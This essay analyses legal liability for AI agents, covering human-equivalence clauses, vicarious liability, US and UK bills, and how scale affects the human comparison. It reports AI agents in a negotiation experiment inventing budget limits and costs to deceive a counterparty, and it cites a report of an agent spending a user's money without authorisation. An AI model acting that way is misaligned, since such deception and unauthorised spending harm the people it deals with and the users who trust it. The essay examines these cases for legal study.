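A Kentucky proposal applies the same idea to criminal law. State Representative Adrielle Camuel wants to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026). *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the aim as preventing people from escaping responsibility for a crime by using AI to carry it out. But someone who tells an agent to steal is already guilty, much as if he had trained a dog to do it. The harder case is a theft that no human intended, and a rule against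 shielding criminals would not cover it.

*Operational Agency* notes that Idaho and Utah already have statutes denying AI systems personhood. A Missouri House bill, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act" (*HB 1769*), would go further by declaring that AI systems are not sentient and can't be spouses, company directors or property owners. It would also void any attempt to shift blame solely onto an AI system.

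Unlike AB 316, the Missouri bill specifies who is responsible for harm. It holds "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible and makes the developer liable only for negligence or defects. Read literally, this makes even a careful user liable. But the bill also says that inadequate supervision "may constitute negligence" by the owner, which would be odd to include if the owner were liable regardless of fault. A court might therefore still require fault. Under the literal reading, the piano's owner would have to compensate the music teacher, whereas Rhode Island's bill was written to protect innocent users like the owner.

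### The employer as a model

Vicarious liability is the closest human model, because an employer pays for its employees' torts even if it chose and supervised them carefully. A company is also generally liable for lies told by someone it appears to have authorised to speak for it. If the chain's buyer had been human, the pottery could have recovered its $20,000 from the chain without showing that a manager knew about the lie.

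Gervais and Nay want courts to apply the same reasoning to AI agents. Their white paper, which Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics published in May 2026, separates three issues that a court can settle independently. The first is status, meaning whether an AI system is a legal person. The second is attribution, meaning who the law treats as having done what the system did. The third is governance, which covers practical arrangements such as insurance.

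Gervais and Nay argue that an AI agent's autonomy should count against companies, which often cite it as a reason not to blame them. An employer that gives an employee more discretion accepts more risk from how the employee uses it. An AI agent's standing instructions are like a job description, so a broad instruction such as "get the lowest price" makes the company responsible for a broad range of conduct.

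One of their experiments closely resembles the chain's negotiations. They had two AI agents negotiate a software licence in 100 sessions. One agent's goals included a low price, and the other's included high revenue. Nobody told either agent to mislead the other, but the agents invented budget limits and costs. Gervais and Nay call this behaviour consistent but don't give a rate. They also let an AI coding tool design, run and initially evaluate the experiments with little human guidance, so the results need repeating. If they hold up, a company that deploys a negotiating agent can hardly call such lies unforeseeable. But some of the invented claims might be lawful bluffing if a human negotiator made them, so a court would still have to decide which ones were unlawful.

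Gervais and Nay propose that courts consider five factors when deciding whether to treat an agent's conduct as intentional:

- how far the agent chose its own course of action
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- how difficult it is to explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- whether the setting was risky or involved vulnerable people

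In a test of the second factor, an agent had to build web software while faults interrupted its work. In 50 trials it sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal.

In the pottery's case, the agent invented the offer without being told to, which favours treating the lie as intentional. A routine purchase between two businesses is fairly low-risk, which counts against it. The white paper doesn't weight the factors, and Lee and colleagues caution that they aren't yet a recognised legal test.

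The factors also don't determine whether the chain or the developer should pay. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers shape the model, deployers choose the setting and safeguards, integrators fit the system into a business's work, and users decide how far to rely on it. The principle is sensible, but the pottery would still have to work out whom to sue and for how much.

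### Where the model strains

#### There is no employee

An employee who lies can lose his job, and the victim can sue him personally. He therefore has his own reasons not to lie, which software may lack.

Users may also have little control over what their agents do. In an example from *Operational Agency*, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent launches several others that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the user is not vicariously liable because he lacks the "right and ability to supervise" what the agents do. That test comes from copyright law, but employment law is less demanding. An employer is liable for what a salesman says on the telephone even when nobody is listening. The argument is therefore stronger for an individual who can't see the agent's steps than for a company that sets the agent's permissions.

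Vicarious liability also protects outsiders rather than the person who gave the instructions. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions a report that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent a user's money without authorisation. If a human assistant did this, the shop might be entitled to keep the money, but the employer could demand it back from the assistant. With an AI agent, the user could realistically seek the money only from the company that supplied it.

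#### There are several possible employers

*Acting with AI* (2026) describes three possible actors: the human who gives the instruction, the developer who determines what the system can do, and the system itself, which chooses how to carry out the instruction. Only the human and the developer can pay damages, and the employment model doesn't determine which of them is the employer.

Courts have faced a similar question about who answers for workers on loan. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, who carelessly injured someone. The House of Lords held the authority liable because the hirer could tell the driver what to move but not how to work the crane. By this reasoning, the developer of an AI purchasing agent resembles the harbour authority, and the company using it resembles the hirer. The company tells the agent what to buy,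 but the developer's training largely determines whether it will lie to get a discount. The comparison is imperfect because the company can also tell the agent how to negotiate, for example by forbidding it to mention rival offers.

When an AI agent takes instructions from two companies, a court may not have to choose which one is liable. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), England's Court of Appeal held two companies equally liable for the negligence of a worker whom both were entitled to control. A legislature could apply the same rule to AI agents.

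#### Nobody remains in control

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Its developer can't correct it, monitor it or switch it off, so the developer has little in common with an employer. The person running it may be the better one to hold responsible, but victims might never find out who that is. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's comparison of abandoned agents to "space junk".

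Rhode Island's H 8052 would not reliably help these victims. To recover damages from the developer, a victim has to show that the user was neither malicious nor careless, which is very difficult if nobody knows who the user was. A rebuttable presumption that an untraceable user was innocent would solve this problem, but it would make developers of open-weight models pay for crimes by people they have never dealt with.

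#### Agents hire people

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, the law researcher Joshua Krook examines what happens when AI agents hire people for physical tasks. A website called RentAHuman already advertises such jobs. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to hand a cold Pepsi to "my human David" at the door of a club in Barcelona.

Suppose an AI agent pays a man to collect a parcel from a porch, and the parcel belongs to somebody else. If he believes the errand is honest, he is not a thief. The law has long treated a person who uses an unwitting helper as having committed the crime himself. In the old English case of Saunders and Archer, a husband was guilty of murder after he gave his wife a poisoned apple and she innocently passed it to their child, who died. But if software arranged the theft and its user had asked only for something lawful, no human had a guilty mind. A human-equivalence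 clause could make a company compensate the parcel's owner, but a court still could not fairly convict anyone of theft.

If the man carelessly knocks over a cyclist on the way, the company that deployed the agent may not have to compensate her, because companies generally aren't liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. She would be in the same position if a human manager had hired the man. Comparing the agent to a human manager therefore helps her only if the agent hired him carelessly, for example by choosing a driver without a licence.

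#### Agents instruct other agents

Human agents can delegate too. If a company's agent has authority to appoint another agent, the company generally answers for both. This rule works well when the chain's purchasing agent starts a second agent to compare prices, since both work for the chain.

This approach works less well when agents from different companies contribute to one crime. Suppose one agent obtains a customer's password, another logs in to her account and a third moves her money. Their different owners may each have given a lawful instruction. H 8052 covers the conduct of "an artificial intelligence system" and has no rule for a wrong that several systems commit together. The customer might have to show that one agent's conduct alone met the definition of a tort or crime.

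#### How large the gap is

Krook applies criminal law, mainly English, to five scenarios, from an agent that exceeds a lawful instruction to a network of agents. Each scenario has four participants: the user, the agent, the developer and the person hired. Of the 20 results, he counts one in which a participant is clearly liable, ten that depend on facts such as knowledge, and nine with no liability.

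These figures make the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine results without liability concern the AI agent itself, which cannot be guilty under current law in any scenario. One of those five counts toward the gap even though the human user in that scenario is clearly guilty. The gap is most serious when an agent turns a lawful instruction into a crime. In that case, neither the user nor the developer is liable, and the person the agent hired is guilty only if he knew what was happening.

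One of the reforms Krook suggests would build on an Australian doctrine under which a company's systems and policies can show its state of mind. A developer that released agents without proper testing could then be reckless even if no single employee was. This is promising because the company would be judged on something it did. Krook also suggests strict liability for users and hired workers when a risk has become common knowledge. That would be harsh on the man collecting the parcel, who probably knows less about the plan than anyone else and earns little from it.

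### Blame on the nearest human

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to take over in an emergency but had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged Vasquez and not Uber, although the company had made several of the decisions that led to the death.

The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her and did not account for people crossing outside a marked crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had reduced the staff in each car from two to one. The Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor oversight of its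 drivers among the contributing factors.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she eventually received three years' probation for endangerment.

Vasquez was partly at fault, because watching the road was her job and she failed to do it. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never needs them, and Uber chose to depend on one person doing so for hours. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

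A human-equivalence clause could have helped with compensation. A person who had watched Herzberg for more than five seconds and kept driving would almost certainly have been negligent, so a court could have made the company pay without deciding how much of the fault was Vasquez's. The clause would not have changed the prosecutors' choice, because they needed either a defendant with a guilty mind of her own or evidence that met the test for convicting a company.

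Badly written clauses could encourage companies to create more jobs like hers. Suppose the kitchen chain pays a junior clerk to approve 500 of its agent's messages an hour. He misses the invented offer, and the developer argues that H 8052 doesn't apply because a careless user caused the pottery's loss. Krook doubts that human review can work for agents that make hundreds of decisions, because it would either slow them drastically or lead reviewers to trust them too readily. A legislature could provide that a reviewer's mistake doesn't release a company from liability if the company gave the reviewer more work than anyone could check.

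### One payer or several

An influential idea in law and economics, associated with Guido Calabresi, is to place liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The Rhode Island Business Coalition similarly proposes that whoever controls each step in an AI model's development should be responsible for that step. It adds that deployers are often best placed to understand the risks of a particular use.

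In the pottery's case, the developer and the chain could both have taken useful precautions. The developer could have trained the model not to invent facts, which would have protected the suppliers of every company that uses it. The chain could have stopped its agent from mentioning rival offers that weren't in the chain's records, which might have taken an afternoon to set up. A law that always made the same company pay would give the other less reason to take precautions.

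Sharing liability gives both companies a reason to be careful, but it makes a lawsuit more expensive. If a court finds the developer 70 percent responsible and the chain 30 percent, the pottery would receive $14,000 from the developer and $6,000 from the chain, but the experts needed to establish those percentages could cost more than $20,000. If the developer is bankrupt and each company owes only its own share, the pottery gets $6,000. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, it could collect the full $20,000 from the chain, which would then have to try to recover $14,000 from the developer.

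The U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), a bill that Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September, combines these approaches. It makes developers liable mainly for careless or defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. A deployer is liable like a developer if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Otherwise, the deployer can leave the case once a solvent developer is in court. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to take on its liability, and can then seek reimbursement.

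S. 2937 would also stop developers from using contracts with deployers to waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. This would help a small chain that has no power to negotiate. But the bill doesn't use the human comparison, so if the pottery can't prove a defect, a lack of care or a broken promise, it may recover nothing, even though a human buyer's lie would have entitled it to $20,000.

Insurance could separate compensating the victim from deciding who was at fault. Under the UK's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer compensates the victim first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Under a similar rule for business agents, the chain's insurer would pay the pottery, and any later dispute about the model would be between two companies with lawyers and access to the records.

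Gervais and Nay suggest compulsory insurance and pooled compensation funds. A pool would be especially useful when nobody can trace the user of an open-weight model. British motorists' premiums already help fund a similar scheme, which compensates people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers. But careful companies would bear part of the cost, and a pool would do little to deter an anonymous criminal.

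Compulsory insurance would also help with companies that can't pay. A business could put its agents in a subsidiary with almost no assets and let the subsidiary go bankrupt after a large claim. Missouri's HB 1769 would let courts hold a parent company directly accountable if it deliberately underfunded a subsidiary to avoid paying for significant harm. Proving that motive could take years, but an insurance requirement would apply before the agents were put to use.

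For business agents, it is probably best to make the deployer pay first and let it recover from the developer. The pottery knows which chain it dealt with, and the chain profited from the lie and can buy insurance. The piano's owner made no such profit and had no practical way to supervise the agent, so there the developer is the better choice. A clause that simply names "the user" would treat companies and private people the same.

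## Scale and ability: when the same act is not the same

Even if a clause makes the right party pay, a victim gets nothing when a person could lawfully have done what the system did. Human-equivalence clauses usually compare a single act by a system with the same act by a person, so they can permit too much or forbid too much. Software can repeat an act millions of times, so the comparison may permit something that is harmless once but damaging at that volume. Software also lacks some human weaknesses, so a rule written to guard against one of them may forbid something that is safe and useful when software does it.

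### A safer doctor with ten million patients

Suppose a doctor who prescribes online handles 10,000 requests a year, and ten of her prescriptions injure the patient. An AI system legally allowed to do the same work injures one patient in 10,000, a tenth of her rate. But it handles 10 million requests a year, so it injures 1,000 people, a hundred times as many as she does. Suppose also that a competent, careful doctor could have made every one of these mistakes, for example because the patient's records were incomplete.

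| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per act | Each prescription with what a careful doctor might have written | No wrong in any of the 1,000 cases |
| Total harm | The system's 1,000 injuries with the doctor's ten | The system does a hundred times as much harm |
| Human performance | The system's 1,000 injuries with the 10,000 that doctors would cause in as many cases | The system prevents 9,000 injuries |

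The per-act test works like the standard-of-care defence in Rhode Island's H 8052 and leaves all 1,000 patients without a claim. The total-harm test penalises a system merely for being widely used, even though a thousand doctors doing the same work would injure far more people.

Comparing the system's performance with doctors' assumes that doctors would otherwise have handled all 10 million requests. But a quick, cheap service also attracts people who would never have seen a doctor. If only 500,000 of the requests replace a doctor's work, doctors would have injured 500 people, while the system injures 1,000. The system reduces injuries only if more than a million requests would otherwise have gone to doctors. The additional patients may still have gained more from treatment than they lost through mistakes, but a court can't find that out by examining one prescription.

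Scale also affects which precautions are reasonable. Suppose checking every request against pharmacy records would cost $500,000 a year and prevent half the injuries, each costing the patient $20,000. The doctor would prevent five injuries, worth $100,000, so no court would expect her to pay for the check. The developer would prevent 500 injuries, worth $10 million. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand weighed the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent. Under that test, a developer that refused to pay for the check would be careless. Ordinary negligence law can therefore take account of scale when it examines the developer's choices, even if every prescription would pass the comparison with a doctor.

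Software's mistakes may also follow a pattern. Suppose 400 of the injured patients have the same rare kidney disorder. A doctor might treat one such patient in her career and learn little from it, but the company sees 400 in a year. A legislature could keep the human comparison and tell courts to imagine a doctor who knows the results of all the system's earlier cases. That doctor would be careless if she kept prescribing the same drug after the first few dozen injuries.

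American discrimination law already has a test based on patterns. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group, even if nobody intended it, unless the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The disparity may be clear across 10,000 rejected applicants even if no single rejection reveals it. The *Harvard Law Review*'s *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* surveyed 75 American bills and laws introduced between 2022 and 2024. Their most common approach to AI bias was to regulate a system's results, for example by requiring tests or audits.

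The survey opens with a 2022 federal suit alleging that Meta's algorithms disproportionately showed Black users housing advertisements for mostly Black areas and white users advertisements for mostly white areas. A court could hardly detect this pattern by examining one advertisement shown to one person. Meta agreed to add a second system that rebalanced the results. But a test based on group outcomes may be open to constitutional challenge, because recent Supreme Court decisions have cast doubt on corrections that take race into account.

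### Laws that already allow for volume and speed

Legislators and judges have changed rules before when machines made a familiar act much easier to do on a large scale. A person can phone a few hundred strangers in a day, while a machine can call millions. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally requires a business to get consent before calling a mobile phone with an autodialler or an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Recipients of unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices are artificial voices under the Act.

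Under the human comparison, a court would generally find nothing wrong with a person making the same sales call, at least if the number was not on the do-not-call register. The 1991 Act, however, restricts the call because no person is speaking.

Rules about particular machines can become outdated, though. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that equipment is an autodialler only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. Equipment that only sends texts to a stored list of customers therefore falls outside that part of the Act, however many it sends.

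A fan who buys four concert tickets does little harm to other fans, but software that buys hundreds within seconds leaves them to pay a reseller's price. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 addresses this by prohibiting getting round the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce their purchase limits. The prohibition doesn't depend on the use of a bot, so it can also apply to a broker whose staff evade the limits by hand.

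Courts have similarly adjusted the rules on police surveillance. An officer may follow a suspect along a public street without a warrant, and in *United States v. Knotts* (1983) the Supreme Court allowed police to do so using a radio beeper. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's mobile phone records, which contained 12,898 location points. The Court held, by five votes to four, that investigators generally need a warrant for such records, even though each point arguably revealed no more than an officer might have seen.

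One of the Court's reasons was that following someone for months used to take so many officers that police rarely did it, while phone tracking is "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient". The expense of human labour had protected people's privacy without any rule. A clause that asks only whether an officer could lawfully have made each observation would not replace that protection.

States are now making similar changes to the law on prices. A market trader who sees a customer's expensive watch may ask for more, but the customer can haggle or walk to the next stall. An online shop can estimate what every visitor will pay, using data the visitor may not know it has. Since November 2025, New York has required many businesses that set prices this way to tell customers that an algorithm set the price using their personal data.

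In 2026 the state's legislature went further and passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban retailers from using personal data to set individual prices, with exceptions for genuine discounts and loyalty programmes. Retailers that automate pricing using other factors would have to disclose what kinds of information affect the price. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reported in June that Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to decide whether to sign it.

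### Rules that guard against human weaknesses

The opposite error occurs when a clause borrows a rule whose purpose doesn't fit software. US lorry drivers carrying goods may generally drive for no more than eleven hours before taking ten hours off, mainly because tired drivers crash. A clause that barred a driverless lorry from doing anything unlawful for a human driver would make it stop after eleven hours, even though software doesn't get tired. Professional licensing raises the same problem where it exists to keep out untrained people and a system has already been shown to be competent.

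A legislature shouldn't simply drop rest rules for lorries driven by software, because a rule may have several purposes and software has its own weaknesses. During a long journey, dirt can cover a lorry's cameras and its brakes can wear, and regular inspections would address those dangers better than a night's rest. A clause could therefore exempt a system from a rule about a human limitation only if the developer showed that the system lacked that limitation and that any danger replacing it was under control. This would take more work than applying the whole traffic code to software, but it would avoid stopping a safe lorry for ten hours.

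### Which human sets the standard

Most clauses don't specify how skilled the imagined human is, but English negligence law has long held beginners to the same standard as competent people. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver on her third lesson hit a lamp post and injured her instructor. The Court of Appeal judged her as a competent, experienced driver, even though she was doing her best. A developer would likewise struggle to argue for a lower standard because its AI system was still learning.

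The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets a demanding human standard. It requires ministers to write safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves, and these must aim for a level of safety at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver's, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government plans to implement it fully in 2027.

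The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. This second aim matters because of scale. Suppose a region's drivers travel 100 million miles a year and injure 100 people. Driverless cars injure half as many people per mile, fewer than even careful drivers would. But they are so cheap and convenient that they replace all human driving, and total travel triples to 300 million miles. They then injure 150 people a year, so the roads are more dangerous even though the cars meet the careful-driver standard.

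A safety level doesn't determine what should happen after a particular crash. A driverless car might avoid nearly all the collisions that people cause but, on rare occasions, hit something any careful person would have seen. Regulators could be right to allow it on the road despite that mistake, but the person it injures still needs compensation, so Britain's separate rule that the insurer pays first is useful.

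A court could hold an AI system to a higher standard of care than any human. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, courts already consider a person's exceptional skill or knowledge when deciding whether he was careful. By the same reasoning, a court could expect a prescribing system to read a patient's entire medical history if it can do so in a second, although a busy doctor could not.

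Requiring a system to match the best one available would be stricter still. Developers release new models every few months, so a system that was excellent in January might fall short by December, and hospitals can't replace their software every time a competing product improves. But a standard based on what everyone else uses can be too low. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. For most uses, competent human performance is a reasonable minimum, and a court can require more when a practical improvement was available to the developer.

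### Abbott's case for equal treatment

Ryan Abbott, a law professor and physician, argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) for AI legal neutrality, the principle that the law should not discriminate between human and AI behaviour. This principle doesn't require making AI systems legal persons. Abbott worries that different rules for the same task distort the choice between people and machines. For example, an American employer pays payroll tax on a cashier's wages but not on a self-checkout machine, so it may replace the cashier even if she would be cheaper without the tax.

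Abbott thinks accident law can have the opposite bias. A human driver generally pays for a crash only if she was careless, while the maker of an automated car may be strictly liable for a defect. If a supplier can prove that its system is safer than a reasonable person, Abbott would apply negligence instead and judge the system's act much as a court judges a person's. Once such systems became common, he would hold people to the system's standard too. A human driver might then have to pay for an accident that no human could have avoided.

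The prescribing example shows roughly how large the distortion is. If the developer had to compensate all 1,000 patients, it would pay $20 million a year, or $2 per request. The mistakes the doctor makes despite taking care cost her patients $20 per request, but she pays none of it. The developer would therefore pay more than the doctor even though its service is safer, as Abbott fears. Still, $2 is unlikely to stop anyone from using software that costs far less than a doctor's time. Removing the developer's liability would also leave 1,000 patients uncompensated, so Abbott's critics can reasonably prefer to keep it.

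Other scholars think AI differs too much from people for equal treatment to work as a general rule. In *We, the Robots?* (2021), Simon Chesterman argues that AI's speed strains existing law, as do its autonomy and opacity. In *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), Frank Pasquale rejects the idea that the law should be neutral between people and machines, because he wants AI to complement professionals rather than replace them.

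The law can also achieve equal treatment by changing the rules for human decisions. A proposed New Jersey bill would let employees contest an adverse decision made with an automated tool and obtain written reasons. Most American employees have no such right when a human manager dismisses them. A legislature could remove the difference by giving everyone the right to reasons. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* favours a similar approach to discrimination law, with efforts to regulate AI leading courts to reconsider the standard for human decisions as well.

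Neutrality is most useful as a default that legislators need a good reason to depart from. Scale is often a good reason. A biased manager affects one office, while a biased hiring tool may reject applicants at hundreds of companies.

### The reverse principle

A human-equivalence clause makes conduct unlawful for AI because it would be unlawful for a person. The reverse principle is that what people may lawfully do without AI should remain lawful with it. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (20 March 2026) recommends that Congress prevent states from "unduly" burdening people who use AI to do something they could lawfully do without it. It also proposes barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models, which could block much of what Florida's attorney general wants to do.

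Montana adopted a related rule in 2025. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on using computing resources "for lawful purposes" to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest if they infringe fundamental rights to property and free expression. The rule doesn't compare the activity with the same activity without AI, and evidence of serious harm from automation could justify a restriction.

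The best argument for the White House's version is that legislators may burden a useful tool merely because it is new. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, suggests that one target may be Colorado's AI Act, which had not taken effect when he wrote in April. The act would require businesses that use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to do annual impact assessments. Businesses whose staff make the same decisions without AI must obey discrimination law but don't have to do these assessments.

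#### Whose activity counts

Kraus also reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, would apply the principle to state laws "banning particular verticals", meaning whole fields of use. Kratsios was responding to New York's S7263 as it stood before the Senate narrowed it in May. Applying the principle to that bill seems odd at first, because S7263 borrows existing rules under which a person who gave the same legal or medical advice without a licence would also be breaking the law.

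The White House's wording refers to "Americans' use of AI", which may make the user the relevant person. A tenant may lawfully write her own answer to an eviction notice without AI, so the reverse principle seems to protect her when she uses a chatbot to write it. S7263 instead treats the chatbot like an unlicensed human adviser. The two principles reach opposite results because they compare the conversation with different people's activities, so a federal statute would have to specify whose activity counts.

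#### What Congress has done

Congress has not enacted the reverse principle, and it had already rejected broader attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 senators voted 99–1 to remove a five-year pause on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill also failed.

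Two House proposals from 2026 would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. A draft of the Great American AI Act would preserve state laws on the deployment and use of AI systems, according to a June document from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but states could still regulate deployers and users, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office (2026).

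The FRONTIER Act also contains a human-equivalence clause. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised conduct that would amount to one of the four crimes listed in SB 53 if a human committed it. If passed, the bill would adopt much of SB 53's threshold while limiting state laws like it. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

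The Senate has made less progress. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that negotiations between Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled. After the November elections, Senate Democrats were debating how to regulate AI quickly in the next Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). In a letter of 19 November, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate "is acting too slowly" and called for independent evaluation of AI and clear rules on accountability. The letter doesn't mention protecting uses that would be lawful without AI.

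#### The same blindness to scale

The reverse principle has the same problem with volume as a human-equivalence clause. A market trader may lawfully guess what a customer can afford, so an online shop could argue that a state may not stop its software from doing so for ten million customers. A person may lawfully telephone a stranger, so a company could argue that a state may not limit its AI sales calls. The reverse principle would have a worse effect, because a legislature can pass another law to cover a harm that a human-equivalence clause misses, whereas a federal version of the reverse principle could prevent a state from doing so.

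The word "unduly" leaves some room for limits based on scale, but the White House doesn't define it. The recommendations would also preserve "laws of general applicability", including laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. The Institute for Law & AI explains in a commentary that, at a minimum, such laws do not single out AI, but that this leaves open what happens to laws that never mention AI but clearly respond to problems it creates. New York's ban on using personal data to set prices could raise that question.

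States could reduce the risk by following the example of the BOTS Act and regulating the harmful practice itself. For example, a state could limit how many unsolicited sales calls a business makes in a day, whether people or software make them. A small firm with three salespeople would never reach the limit, but a company with a thousand AI callers would. Congress could also add to the reverse principle a sentence expressly allowing states to regulate harm caused by the volume, speed or reach of an activity.
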